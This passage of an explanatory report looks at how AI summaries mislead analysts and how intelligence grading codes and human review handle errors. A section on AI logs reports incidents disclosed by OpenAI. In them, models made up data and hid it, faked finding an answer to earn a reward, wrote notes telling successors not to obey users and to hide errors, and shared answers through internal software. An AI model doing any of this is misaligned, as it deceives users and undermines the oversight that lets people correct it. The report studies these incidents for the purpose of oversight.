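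The AI Incident Database, a separate project with human editors, is more careful. The description in its *Incident 1400* refers to one non-existent match in material "used to justify" the ban, and uses "reportedly" where it relies on the press. The entry also lists the chief inspector's letter, so readers can check the description against it.

The database also offers machine translations, and the Japanese one adds new errors. In the title of AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1400*, "Copilot" is translated as 副操縦士, the co-pilot of an aircraft, so the police appear to have relied on false information obtained by a co-pilot. The description below the title keeps the name "Microsoft Copilot", so a Japanese reader who reads on will probably work out what happened, but a program that collects only titles will pick up just the mistranslation.

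Another mistranslation on the page is harder to spot. The Guardian's English headline mentions a "Maccabi Tel Aviv ban" without saying that it applied to the fans, which British readers could work out for themselves. The Japanese translation fills in the missing detail incorrectly, describing a ban on playing in the match.

### Logs and self-reports of AI systems

AI safety teams have to find out what an AI agent did during a task, but the full record can be too long to read. They can have another model summarise it, or they can read the agent's own account. The agent's account has an additional weakness, because the agent may misreport its mistakes.

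In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. According to 李's article *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为*, one model could not find the data it needed, made up "plausible historical values" and hid this until someone asked explicitly. Another finished a coding task, uploaded its answer to the internet and then pretended to have found it with a browser, to earn a reward in training.

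Two of the incidents involved notes that agents write during long tasks, for themselves or for a successor. One model used its notes to tell its successor to consider itself the user's equal and not to obey. Another wrote summaries that included instructions to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from the user. The system a team is trying to monitor can therefore plant instructions itself, and a team that reads only the final answer won't see them.

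Many outlets covered the statement, including The Irish Times in *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026), but they all depended on OpenAI for the facts. OpenAI had little reason to invent incidents that embarrassed it. The coverage also simplified the incidents. The page description of Constantin's *Not solved* (2026) refers to "six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data", although in one case models had used internal software as a message board to exchange answers.

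OpenAI did not say how often its models behave like this, and most of the behaviour appeared during training. But it said it did not believe the AI industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026).

#### Can a model check the record?

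In the threat-intelligence tests, Qian asked the two cheap models to check attackers they had extracted themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 93% of the correct ones relevant to the attack, but also 92.5% of the wrong ones, so its check was almost worthless. GLM-5.3-Flash did better, accepting 87% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones.

Models can also misjudge why another model failed. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-5 attributed 14% of failures to memorised patterns, compared with 8% for human annotators. A safety team that used such a model to sort its logs might spend its time on the wrong problem.

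Chen and colleagues report that their AI judge agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time. They had twice refined its instructions using the experts' feedback on about 100 articles, so agreement on new material might be lower. Agreement is also a poor measure for rare behaviour. If 20 out of 10,000 logs contain a hidden mistake, a model that summarises every log as "nothing unusual" will be right 99.8% of the time and miss all 20. A team needs to know what share of the bad logs a summariser catches, and measuring that requires a set of logs known to be bad.

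METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew a more optimistic conclusion from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found from its own observations and incidents shared by OpenAI that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR considered this reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and would probably catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. The argument has some force, since a company with poor monitoring would have had fewer incidents to share. But METR also describes the behaviour as fairly overt, so catching it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch a model that was better at hiding.

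OpenAI has also tried to make models report more honestly on their own answers. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after an answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses how well it followed them and notes anything uncertain. A second model rewards the confession for being complete and accurate. This encourages the first model to admit mistakes, but only if the second can recognise them. If the second model overlooks a made-up number, a confession that omits it will get the same reward as one that admits it.

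## Grading sources and claims

OpenAI's confessions have a model assess its own answer. In intelligence agencies, the officer who receives a report does a similar job and marks it with a short code such as B2. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code* traces this code to Britain's Director of Naval Intelligence in 1939. NATO still uses it, and the British police have their own code.

### The Admiralty system

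The letter grades the source, and the number grades the piece of information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
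| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Any letter can go with any number. The letter depends on roughly how often the source's past reports turned out to be true, and the number on how well this report fits everything else the officer knows. According to Pangea Research, a B2 means that the source has a strong record and the information is consistent with other reports, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

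An F for a source or a 6 for a claim means that the officer has no basis for judging it, for example because the source is new or nobody has reported on the subject before. These are not the lowest grades, so a program that sorts the codes alphabetically would wrongly rank a new source below a known liar.

The two grades are separate because a reliable source can be wrong and an unreliable one can be right. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source* points out that a reliable source without direct access may sincerely pass on something false, while a source with access and a motive to deceive can tailor a report to mislead. At the fictional water utility, a trusted engineer might say that someone logged in to the pump controls last night, but if the logs show no login, the claim is graded B4. If a salesman who often exaggerates threats says that someone scanned the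 network, and the logs confirm it, the claim is graded E1. An officer who based the number on the letter would misgrade both claims.

An older NATO text that Dragos reproduces tells officers to consider the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information "independently of each other". It reserves a credibility grade of 5, "improbable", for information that contradicts earlier reports or departs markedly from a target's established behaviour. A true report can meet both conditions. In 2002, for example, an accurate report that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons would have contradicted much of what the American agencies had on file, and an officer following this definition could have graded it 5.

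### The police code

British police use a system called 3×5×2, which College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* sets out. The 3 stands for three grades of source:

- 1: reliable
- 2: untested
- 3: not reliable

The 5 stands for five grades of information:

- A: the source knows it first-hand
- B: the source knows it indirectly, but separate first-hand intelligence corroborates it
- C: someone else told the source
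- D: there is no means of assessing it
- E: there is reason to think it is false

The 2 stands for two handling codes: P, which lets staff share the report freely for policing purposes, and C, which lets them share it only under conditions. Staff should seek corroboration before they act on anything from an untested or unreliable source. The corroboration must not come from the same original source, so copied reports like those that made the evidence on Iraq look stronger do not count.

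The police letter mostly records how the source knows something, which an officer can often find out by asking. Two officers are more likely to disagree about whether a claim is "probably true", because they have to judge the claim itself.

The police grade the source with a number and the information with a letter, the reverse of NATO's system. A police 2B means corroborated second-hand information from an untested source, whereas a NATO B2 means probably true information from a usually reliable one. Pangea Research's *The 5x5x5 System* explains that police forces used to grade sources on five levels and moved to three so that officers under time pressure could grade faster and more consistently. The old system used the letter for the source, and reports graded that way are still in police databases. An AI model that merges reports from several forces and years has to identify which system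 each grade comes from.

#### Did anyone grade the Copilot result?

The official findings on the Birmingham football ban do not show that anyone graded the Copilot result. Cooke, the chief inspector, mentions no grade for it in his letter of January 2026. Some of the material in the report of 24 October had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, but he does not say whether this included the imaginary West Ham match.

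An officer grading Copilot's output about the match could not have given it an A, because Copilot was not a first-hand source. A B would have required separate first-hand intelligence. The grade would therefore have been C if Copilot cited a page and D if it did not. For either grade, the guidance calls for corroboration before anyone acts, which here would have meant looking up Maccabi's fixtures.

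But a grade alone might not have told the advisory group that the claim came from AI. To protect informants, the College of Policing forbids staff to indicate in the text of an intelligence report whether the source is human or technical. The rule makes sense for a hidden microphone, but when the source is a chatbot, there is no informant to protect, and the rule hides what the reader most needs to know, which is that the claim came from AI.

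Grading also changes what people call information. A UK government policy document says staff should regard information as intelligence once it has an evaluation and a handling code. The policy makes no exception for low grades, so even a chatbot's answer that an officer suspects is false could be filed as "intelligence".

### The American rules

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, relies more on descriptions of sources than on codes in finished analysis. Its Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs how agencies cite sources in the analysis they send out. The current version dates from 2015, but FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities* quotes the 2007 version, which required "consistent and structured sourcing information" for all significant reporting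 that a judgment depends on.

In Directive 203, which sets the standards for the analysis itself, ODNI requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and the factors that affect them. A third directive, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), adds that sourcing should let readers find and retrieve the sources. Readers of the report on the Chinese ship could hardly have done that, since the claim about nuclear cargo came from a chatbot and the report evidently did not say so prominently. It is unclear whether these rules covered that report, which came from a military command.

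Directive 203 also gives probability words fixed meanings:

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Words such as "likely" describe how probable an event is. Analysts express their confidence in the judgment separately, as low, moderate or high, and must not put both in one sentence. An analyst might judge another break-in likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on a single source.

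The idea goes back to *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay by the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent. He wanted analysts to separate what they knew for certain from what they had judged by reasoning, and to show how sure they were of each key statement. In 1951, his office wrote that there was a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on those words what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

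According to Pangea Research, Directives 203 and 206 don't include instructions for documenting an analyst's use of an AI tool, but the newer Standard 206-01, on open sources, does. Jason Barrett, who leads this work at ODNI, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that the standard was the first of several necessary updates.

### How well people grade

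Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) examined the use of Admiralty grades in reports that soldiers filed during a US Army field exercise. Samet (1975) summarises their results in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of those that did, 74% were graded B2, and 87% had a letter and number of the same rank, as in A1, B2 or C3.

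The letter and number grades ought to be correlated, because reliable sources do tend to give true information, and most sources in an exercise may really have been good. A match between the grades therefore doesn't prove careless grading. But if graders just copied the rank of the letter, readers learned nothing new from the number. In a follow-up with officers on an intelligence course, about half of the numbers differed from the instructors' answers, while the letters differed much less often. A flow chart that guided officers through the choice did not improve their grades.

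Samet then studied how people read the grades, testing 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the grades before. In one task, the captains compared two reports that each predicted an attack on a different camp, and judged which attack was more likely. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number, as with A3 and C1. The captains chose the report with the better number in 72% of cases, and in 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later.

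In another task, they gave the probability that a report was true for each combination of letter and number. Some of the averages were:

| | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 (probably true)** | 86% | 74% | 56% |
| **3 (possibly true)** | 74% | 60% | 40% |

Across the whole scale, lowering the letter by two steps had about the same effect as lowering the number by one. The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades but disagreed about what each one meant. One captain took "fairly reliable", on its own, to mean a 40% chance of being true, while another took it to mean 80%. That range is two thirds as wide as the one Kent found for "serious possibility".

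Only ten of the 37 officers treated the letter and number as independent when Samet asked them to predict one from the other. When he asked directly, 24 said they could not truly judge the two independently. Even so, 31 blamed any problems on the officers who used the scales, and only six blamed the scales. Samet had excluded 12 other officers because some of their answers were incoherent, so officers in general were probably less consistent than these results suggest.

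Samet wanted to replace the two grades with one number, the probability that the report is true. That would remove the dispute over "fairly reliable", but a manager who reads "50%" cannot tell whether a good source has said something odd or an unknown source has said something plausible. She would ask the good source how it knows, but she would look for someone else to confirm the unknown source's claim. Samet did propose keeping a separate record of each source's reliability, but mainly for the people who manage intelligence collection.

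Conflicting grades seem to be especially hard to use. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, describe an earlier experiment in which intelligence analysts judged the same grades twice. Their answers were less consistent for conflicting grades such as A5 and E1 than for matching ones such as A1 and E5. Kelly and colleagues warn that the scoring method may have produced some of this difference, because it tended to show smaller errors for very high and very low probabilities. Unlike Samet's captains, the analysts showed no sign of giving the number more weight than the letter.

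Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that systems for grading sources and claims mask subjective judgment instead of guiding it. A grade of B2 looks like a measurement, but another officer might have given the same report a C3. B2 is also a comfortable grade to give, because the officer can rate the source well without vouching for the claim. Irwin and Mandel would replace fixed, all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines that depend on the context.

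SANS, which teaches the system to network defenders, playfully calls it a "BS detector". Practitioners like these defend it on modest grounds, arguing that choosing a grade makes someone ask where a claim came from and what else supports it, and that a rough answer is better than none. Samet's results partly support this defence, because the captains mostly agreed on the order, and an order is enough for a team that only needs to decide which of 40 claims to check first. The defence is much weaker where graders write B2 out of habit, because they haven't asked where the claim came from or what supports it.

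### What a summary does to grades

Suppose three claims reach the water utility on the same afternoon:

- B2: A security company with a good record says that attackers got into two utilities through version 4 of the remote-access program.
- E4: An anonymous account that has raised false alarms before says that the attackers will strike again on Friday.
- No grade: A chatbot says that the vendor's patch stops them.

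A model merges them into one sentence: "The attackers who got into two utilities through version 4 will strike again on Friday, but the vendor's patch will stop them." Each part comes from the model's sources, but all three now sound equally certain, and a manager who already knows about the two break-ins may well believe the rest.

The captains in Samet's study gave a B2 an average 81% chance of being true and an E4 a 24% chance. A sentence with several claims can't be more likely to be true than its least likely claim, so this one has at most a 24% chance of being entirely true. If the first two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.81 × 0.24, or about 19%, and any doubt about the patch makes the whole sentence less likely still.

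Giving the whole sentence one grade does not solve the problem. The average of the two probabilities is about 53%, which is too low for the break-ins and more than twice too high for Friday. Using the worst grade would lead the manager to ignore the break-ins. The grades have to stay with the claims:

> A security company with a good record reports that attackers got into two utilities through version 4 (B2). An anonymous account with a history of false alarms predicts another attack on Friday, and no other report supports this (E4). A chatbot said that the vendor's patch stops the attackers, but it gave no source and nobody has checked the claim (ungraded).

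This version is more than twice as long as the merged sentence, but it lets the manager treat each claim differently. She might cut off remote access tonight, phone the vendor about the patch, and wait for better evidence before calling in extra staff for Friday. If the digest has no room for this version, the model should leave out a claim that no decision depends on and keep the grades on the others.

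A grade can also mislead when it is copied correctly. If the model writes "Attackers are breaking into utilities through version 4 (B2)", it has attached the officer's grade for a claim about two utilities to a broader claim of its own, which nobody has graded. Words of doubt often disappear over several rounds of summarising. A two-character code may last longer because a program can check that it is still there, but that check would not detect a change in the claim next to it.

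### Grading an AI system

A chatbot's evidence about the world comes from documents, so its output can be no better supported than those documents are. It had no direct knowledge of the Chinese ship's cargo or of what the attackers were thinking. It may usefully detect that two documents contradict each other, but it cannot determine which is right without further evidence. A security camera differs because it records what happens in front of it, which is why the police guidance accepts it as a source.

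One option is to grade the document that the summary relies on, rather than the AI system. The analyst opens the document, grades it and its claim, and cites it directly, using the chatbot only as a search engine. This works well against fabrications, and would have removed the West Ham match, because a claim is dropped when there is no document to grade. However, someone has to open every document, which many teams use AI summaries to avoid.

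Another option is to grade the system separately for each task by its past accuracy, since a single grade for all tasks would be misleading. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 69% to 88% of the addresses and other traces that models extracted from threat reports were correct, but only 18% to 35% of the attack techniques were. Samet's captains, on average, read an A as 86%, a B as 73%, a D as 36% and an E as 18%. By that standard, the models would get roughly an A or B for traces and a D or E for techniques.

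A grade per task suits work that produces too many results for anyone to read individually. But the team has to build a test with known answers and rerun it whenever the supplier changes the model. Even a current grade is an average. A model that gets most addresses right may still miss those in dense tables, and an attacker who plants a false claim will avoid the kinds that the model usually catches.

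The last option is to treat every AI system as an unassessed source, which is an F in NATO's code or a 2 in the police one. This is quick because it needs no testing. The police guidance says that a source without a proven record of competence and true information should count as "not reliable", but it also has a separate grade for untested sources. "Untested" seems the better fit for a new chatbot, and "not reliable" for one that has already invented a football match. The drawback is that if every summary has an F, staff may stop noticing it, just as a B2 was little help to readers when three quarters of the graded reports had one.

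The first option is the best default for claims that a decision depends on, since there are usually few of them. An F makes sense for anything the analyst has not traced to a document. Grading by task is worth the effort mainly for automated feeds. A second AI model's agreement should not raise a grade to "confirmed by other sources", because both models may have read the same page or made the same error.

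Teams could also ask a model to do the grading. Under the police guidance, officers ask a source how it knows what it reports, but a chatbot's answer to that question is more text that needs checking. Recent tests of models in similar roles are discouraging. In 2025, the small ChatGPT model that Thelwall and colleagues tested never mentioned a retraction, and the models in Kim and colleagues' study rated weaker models too generously. In 2026, one of Qian's two cheap models could barely tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, although the other did better. None of these studies used the Admiralty grades, and the first two tested models that are now old, so a current model might do better at assigning a letter and a number. Before relying on a model, a team should compare its grades with those of several experienced officers, who will also disagree with one another.

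### Confidence as a number

Network defenders exchange much of their threat intelligence in formats that software can read. In STIX, one of the most widely used, an optional field called "confidence" holds a whole number from 0 to 100 for how sure the author is that the information is correct. If the field is empty, the author's confidence is unknown, which is different from zero. The STIX specification includes tables for converting other scales, including NATO's numbers. Its values are lower than the probabilities that Samet's captains gave when they saw only the number:

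| NATO grade | Captains' average | STIX confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% | 90 |
| 2: probably true | 79% | 70 |
| 3: possibly true | 61% | 50 |
| 4: doubtful | 38% | 30 |
| 5: improbable | 21% | 10 |
| 6: truth cannot be judged | Not asked | Empty |

The table converts only the number and ignores the letter, which matters more than the gap of about ten points. An A2 and an E2 both become 70, although the captains put them at 86% and 56%. A firewall that blocks every address with a confidence of 70 or more would block both.

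MISP, a platform that many organisations use to share threat data, can store separate grades for a source and its information. It does this with tags from a list called *Admiralty Scale*, such as `admiralty-scale:source-reliability="b"`. MISP can also convert the tags to numbers so that software can score an item. "Reliability cannot be judged" becomes 50, the same as "fairly reliable", so an unknown source gets a middling score.

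A number in such a field may come from an analyst, a formula or an AI model, and the field does not show which. A model's number can be badly misleading. The models in Qian's tests typically stated at least 80% confidence whatever the quality of the answer, and in the STIX table any value of 80 or more corresponds to "confirmed by other sources".

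## Why readers miss errors in summaries

A low grade on a claim is useful only if the reader notices and acts on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can prevent this. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on something false, as the manager of the fictional water utility would if she relied on the invented patch. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as she would if she kept the default password because the summary left it out.

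To catch an error, a reader has to doubt the claim, check it successfully and let the result change the decision. If she doubts half of the false claims, checks half of those and finds the error in half of her checks, she catches one in eight. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI answers. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether they had doubted it. There is therefore better evidence on how often readers miss errors than on why they miss them.

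### Fluent text seems reliable

Polished writing used to take effort, so readers could treat it as a rough sign of care. A language model writes equally smooth sentences whether or not it has the facts. In 2025, a former intelligence officer with US special operations units warned that a model may predict the next word with near certainty and the next ten with much less, but its output doesn't show the difference. Intelligence analysts, by contrast, usually have to say how sure they are.

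Fluent writing plausibly misleads readers, but there is little direct evidence that it does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested whether fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites three studies in which explanations made people agree with AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers using the full reference document, a few relevant passages from it, or an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, at about the same quality. They also worked fast with the AI explanations, but they trusted them too much and made more mistakes. A tool that checks summaries against their sources could have the same effect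 if it writes a paragraph defending its verdict.

### Checking costs more than reading

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* is based on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. The typical AI summary above their Google results was 67 words long, which takes less than half a minute to read. 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, and opening three sources and finding the right passages would take several minutes. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

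The gap between 8% and 15% may partly reflect what people were searching for, because questions were more likely to produce a summary. Pew also recorded at most three links per summary, so it may have missed some clicks. Many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, don't need a check. But even if the true figure were several times higher than 1%, people would still rarely open the sources.

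Chatbot users open sources more often, at least when researchers are observing them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users clicked on about 12% of references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates in the study. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. Surveys also suggest that checking is uncommon. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users said they verify AI-generated content.

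In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, asked 319 workers for their reasons. The participants came from many occupations and used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. Forty-four people mentioned a lack of time. One sales representative with a daily quota wrote that they "don't have much room to ponder over the result". Another 58 people had trouble inspecting the output, for instance because they didn't know the subject. An analyst who uses AI to summarise a document in a language she can't read has the same problem.

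Skipping a check is often sensible. If a check costs £10 in staff time and always finds the error, it pays only when

chance of an error > £10 ÷ cost of acting on the error

If checking a claim costs £10, the check is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 20% for a mistake that would cost £50, but above only 0.2% for one that would cost £5,000. Mistakes in most of a digest's claims would cost little, so a reader can reasonably skip hundreds of checks and then, out of habit, skip one where a mistake would be expensive.

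Opening a source doesn't always help readers catch an error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without an AI tool that cites its sources. The tool made them more accurate overall. But when the tool was wrong and a physician looked at a citation and judged that it supported the tool's answer, the physician gave up an initially correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, though this is a small sample.

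### Rare errors are hard to stay alert for

Suppose one summary in 50 contains an error that would change a decision, and a reviewer catches 30% of these errors. On average, she will find one error in every 167 summaries. If she reads ten summaries per working day, she will typically go more than three weeks between finds. She usually won't hear about the errors she missed, so the error rate will seem to her less than a third of what it is.

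*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Readers may therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, but the model can still be the safer choice. For example, if errors fall from 10% of summaries to 2% while the share that readers catch falls from 50% to 20%, the share of summaries with an uncaught error falls from 5% to 1.6%.

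Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey. For each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do a task, on a five-point scale, people had about half the odds of having thought critically about it. People with more confidence in their own ability had higher odds. General trust in AI made no measurable difference, so someone sceptical of AI may still accept a summary without checking it because they trust AI with that kind of task. The survey can't show whether the confidence was misplaced, and checking less is a good use of time where the AI performs well.

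The former special operations officer worries that planners who leave the work to AI will lose the skills and judgment they gain from planning. The officer relies mainly on a study of people writing essays, which is weak evidence about experienced analysts. Lee and colleagues also warn that people who think critically only when the stakes are high may be out of practice by then, but their single survey cannot show skills declining.

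Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

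Experiments that test whether readers catch errors in summaries contain far more errors than a working system should produce. If people are less alert when errors are rare, these experiments may overstate the share of errors readers catch at work. But participants also have less at stake than a manager deciding whether to send out engineers, so they may read less carefully.

### When a summary agrees with the reader

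According to Blanchard and colleagues, people seldom judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to, such as a conflict with what they already know. A false claim that fits the reader's expectations doesn't prompt them to check. The chief inspector found confirmation bias among the police in Birmingham, who had little reason to question a search result that made Maccabi's fans seem more dangerous.

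It is partly reasonable for readers to accept claims that match what they already believe, because a claim that fits other good evidence is more likely to be true. The reasoning fails when the belief and the summary come from the same source. If a manager reads an exaggerated news article about an advisory in the morning, a summary of that article in the afternoon will seem to confirm her belief.

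Many experiments count only how often advice changes people's minds, so they miss cases where advice confirms a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed aircraft to 9,000 members of the public in nine countries and asked whether each one was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Someone who had misidentified an aircraft and then heard the AI agree had no reason to switch, so their wrong final answer did not count towards the rate of switching.

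### Who is supposed to check

In Lee and colleagues' survey, 11 people said that thinking critically about the output wasn't part of their job. One, who used ChatGPT for marketing campaigns, said that "verification and rewriting is handled by another part of the team". This works if the other part of the team knows it is expected to check. In a longer chain, the analyst may expect a reviewer to open the sources, while the reviewer assumes that the analyst already has. The officers who received the report on the Chinese ship could easily have thought that a person had identified the cargo.

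Readers may not know that a machine wrote the text. In an experiment from *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 387 of about 2,000 participants were wrong about whether they had seen an AI summary. The label was in fairly small print.

Courts have been clearer about who is responsible. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. Courts in several countries have also punished lawyers for filing citations that AI had invented. Such rulings give organisations a reason to check, but they don't settle whether the analyst or the reviewer should open the source.

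### When people check, and when they distrust too much

People do check when they can see the harm a mistake could do. Lee and colleagues found that 116 participants said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes, while 44 gave lack of time as a reason they didn't. One participant who used ChatGPT for pharmacy training records double-checked them because an error could lead to suspension.

General warnings help much less than specific ones. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people notice its errors in three kinds of task. A warning that "this tool often misses tables" is probably more useful to an analyst than a warning that "AI may be inaccurate".

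Readers who start with the source also seem to do better. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people at two universities 15 minutes to summarise a 700-word science article with a chatbot's help. The researchers had planted 11 errors in the chatbot's version, such as replacing "particulates" with "cells" in a statement about what sneezing flushes out. People who let few errors through tended to scroll carefully through the article at the start, while those who kept many tended to paste long passages at the end. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply be more likely both to read the source first and to catch errors. Asking the chatbot about an error would not have helped, because the researchers had told it to stand by its mistakes.

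Too little trust can also cause harm. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with no background in AI are wary of it and that those with a little trust it too much. But the advice was randomly right or wrong, and the rate includes switches made after either kind. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing,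 so many had good reason to want advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but this description hardly affected the public. The cadets' training may explain the difference between the groups. Cadets also did much better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), but a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

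The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust of the AI. If the advice was correct in about half of the trials, people were counted as rejecting roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include everyone who kept their first answer, even when that answer was correct and matched the AI's.

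Making people more suspicious isn't enough. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites studies in which measures such as forcing people to think before accepting an answer reduced their reliance on wrong answers but did not make their reliance more appropriate overall. A team that starts ignoring summaries after one bad one may miss a real warning.

### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

Organisations often answer concerns about AI errors by promising a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the output before anyone acts on it. The protection this gives depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches.

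Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address the errors adequately. If that range applies to each error, about three in ten physicians edited the draft but left the error in, so an edited draft hasn't necessarily been fact-checked. All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics, yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

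Other reviewers have done much better. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers found one fabrication in 50 AI drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six reviewing physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

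| Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught or resisted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists | Wrong suggestions about mammograms | 20% (inexperienced) to 46% (very experienced) |
| 20 primary care physicians | Errors in draft replies to patients | 25–35% |
| Physicians using a tool that cites sources | Wrong answers with a citation that seemed to support them | 35% (8 of 23) |
| Young members of the public | Wrong advice about aircraft | At most 82% |
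| West Point cadets | Wrong advice about aircraft | At most 92% |
| 6 emergency physicians | One fabricated treatment | 83% (5 of 6) |
| Reviewers of speech-recognition notes | Clinically significant errors | About 88% |

The aircraft figures are upper limits because they include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. The tasks differ too much for an average to be meaningful, but the range is wide enough that human review alone is weak evidence that errors were caught.

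What the reviewer already knows probably explains part of the difference. A doctor who has just treated a patient knows whether there was a splint, and a misheard word often looks odd. The physicians answering messages had to notice a plausible mistake in a fluent reply. A manager reading a threat digest is in a similar position because she didn't see the attack happen.

None of these experiments tested working intelligence or security analysts on summaries. The cadets were closest to a security role, but they were students looking at aircraft. Google's security analysts noticed factual errors in AI incident summaries, but they had been assigned to compare those summaries with human-written ones. Nobody had planted the errors, so it is unclear how many the analysts missed.

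According to *For the record*, omissions may be even harder to catch. In the emergency department study, the drafts contained six omissions, and 58% of the notes physicians wrote by hand left out the same items. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were unimportant. That may be right, but it also means that a physician reviewing the draft might well not have noticed that they were missing.

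Doctors can report only the errors they notice, so their reports aren't enough to tell how well review works. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of the 141 who used AI note-takers said they find errors in 10–30% of their notes.

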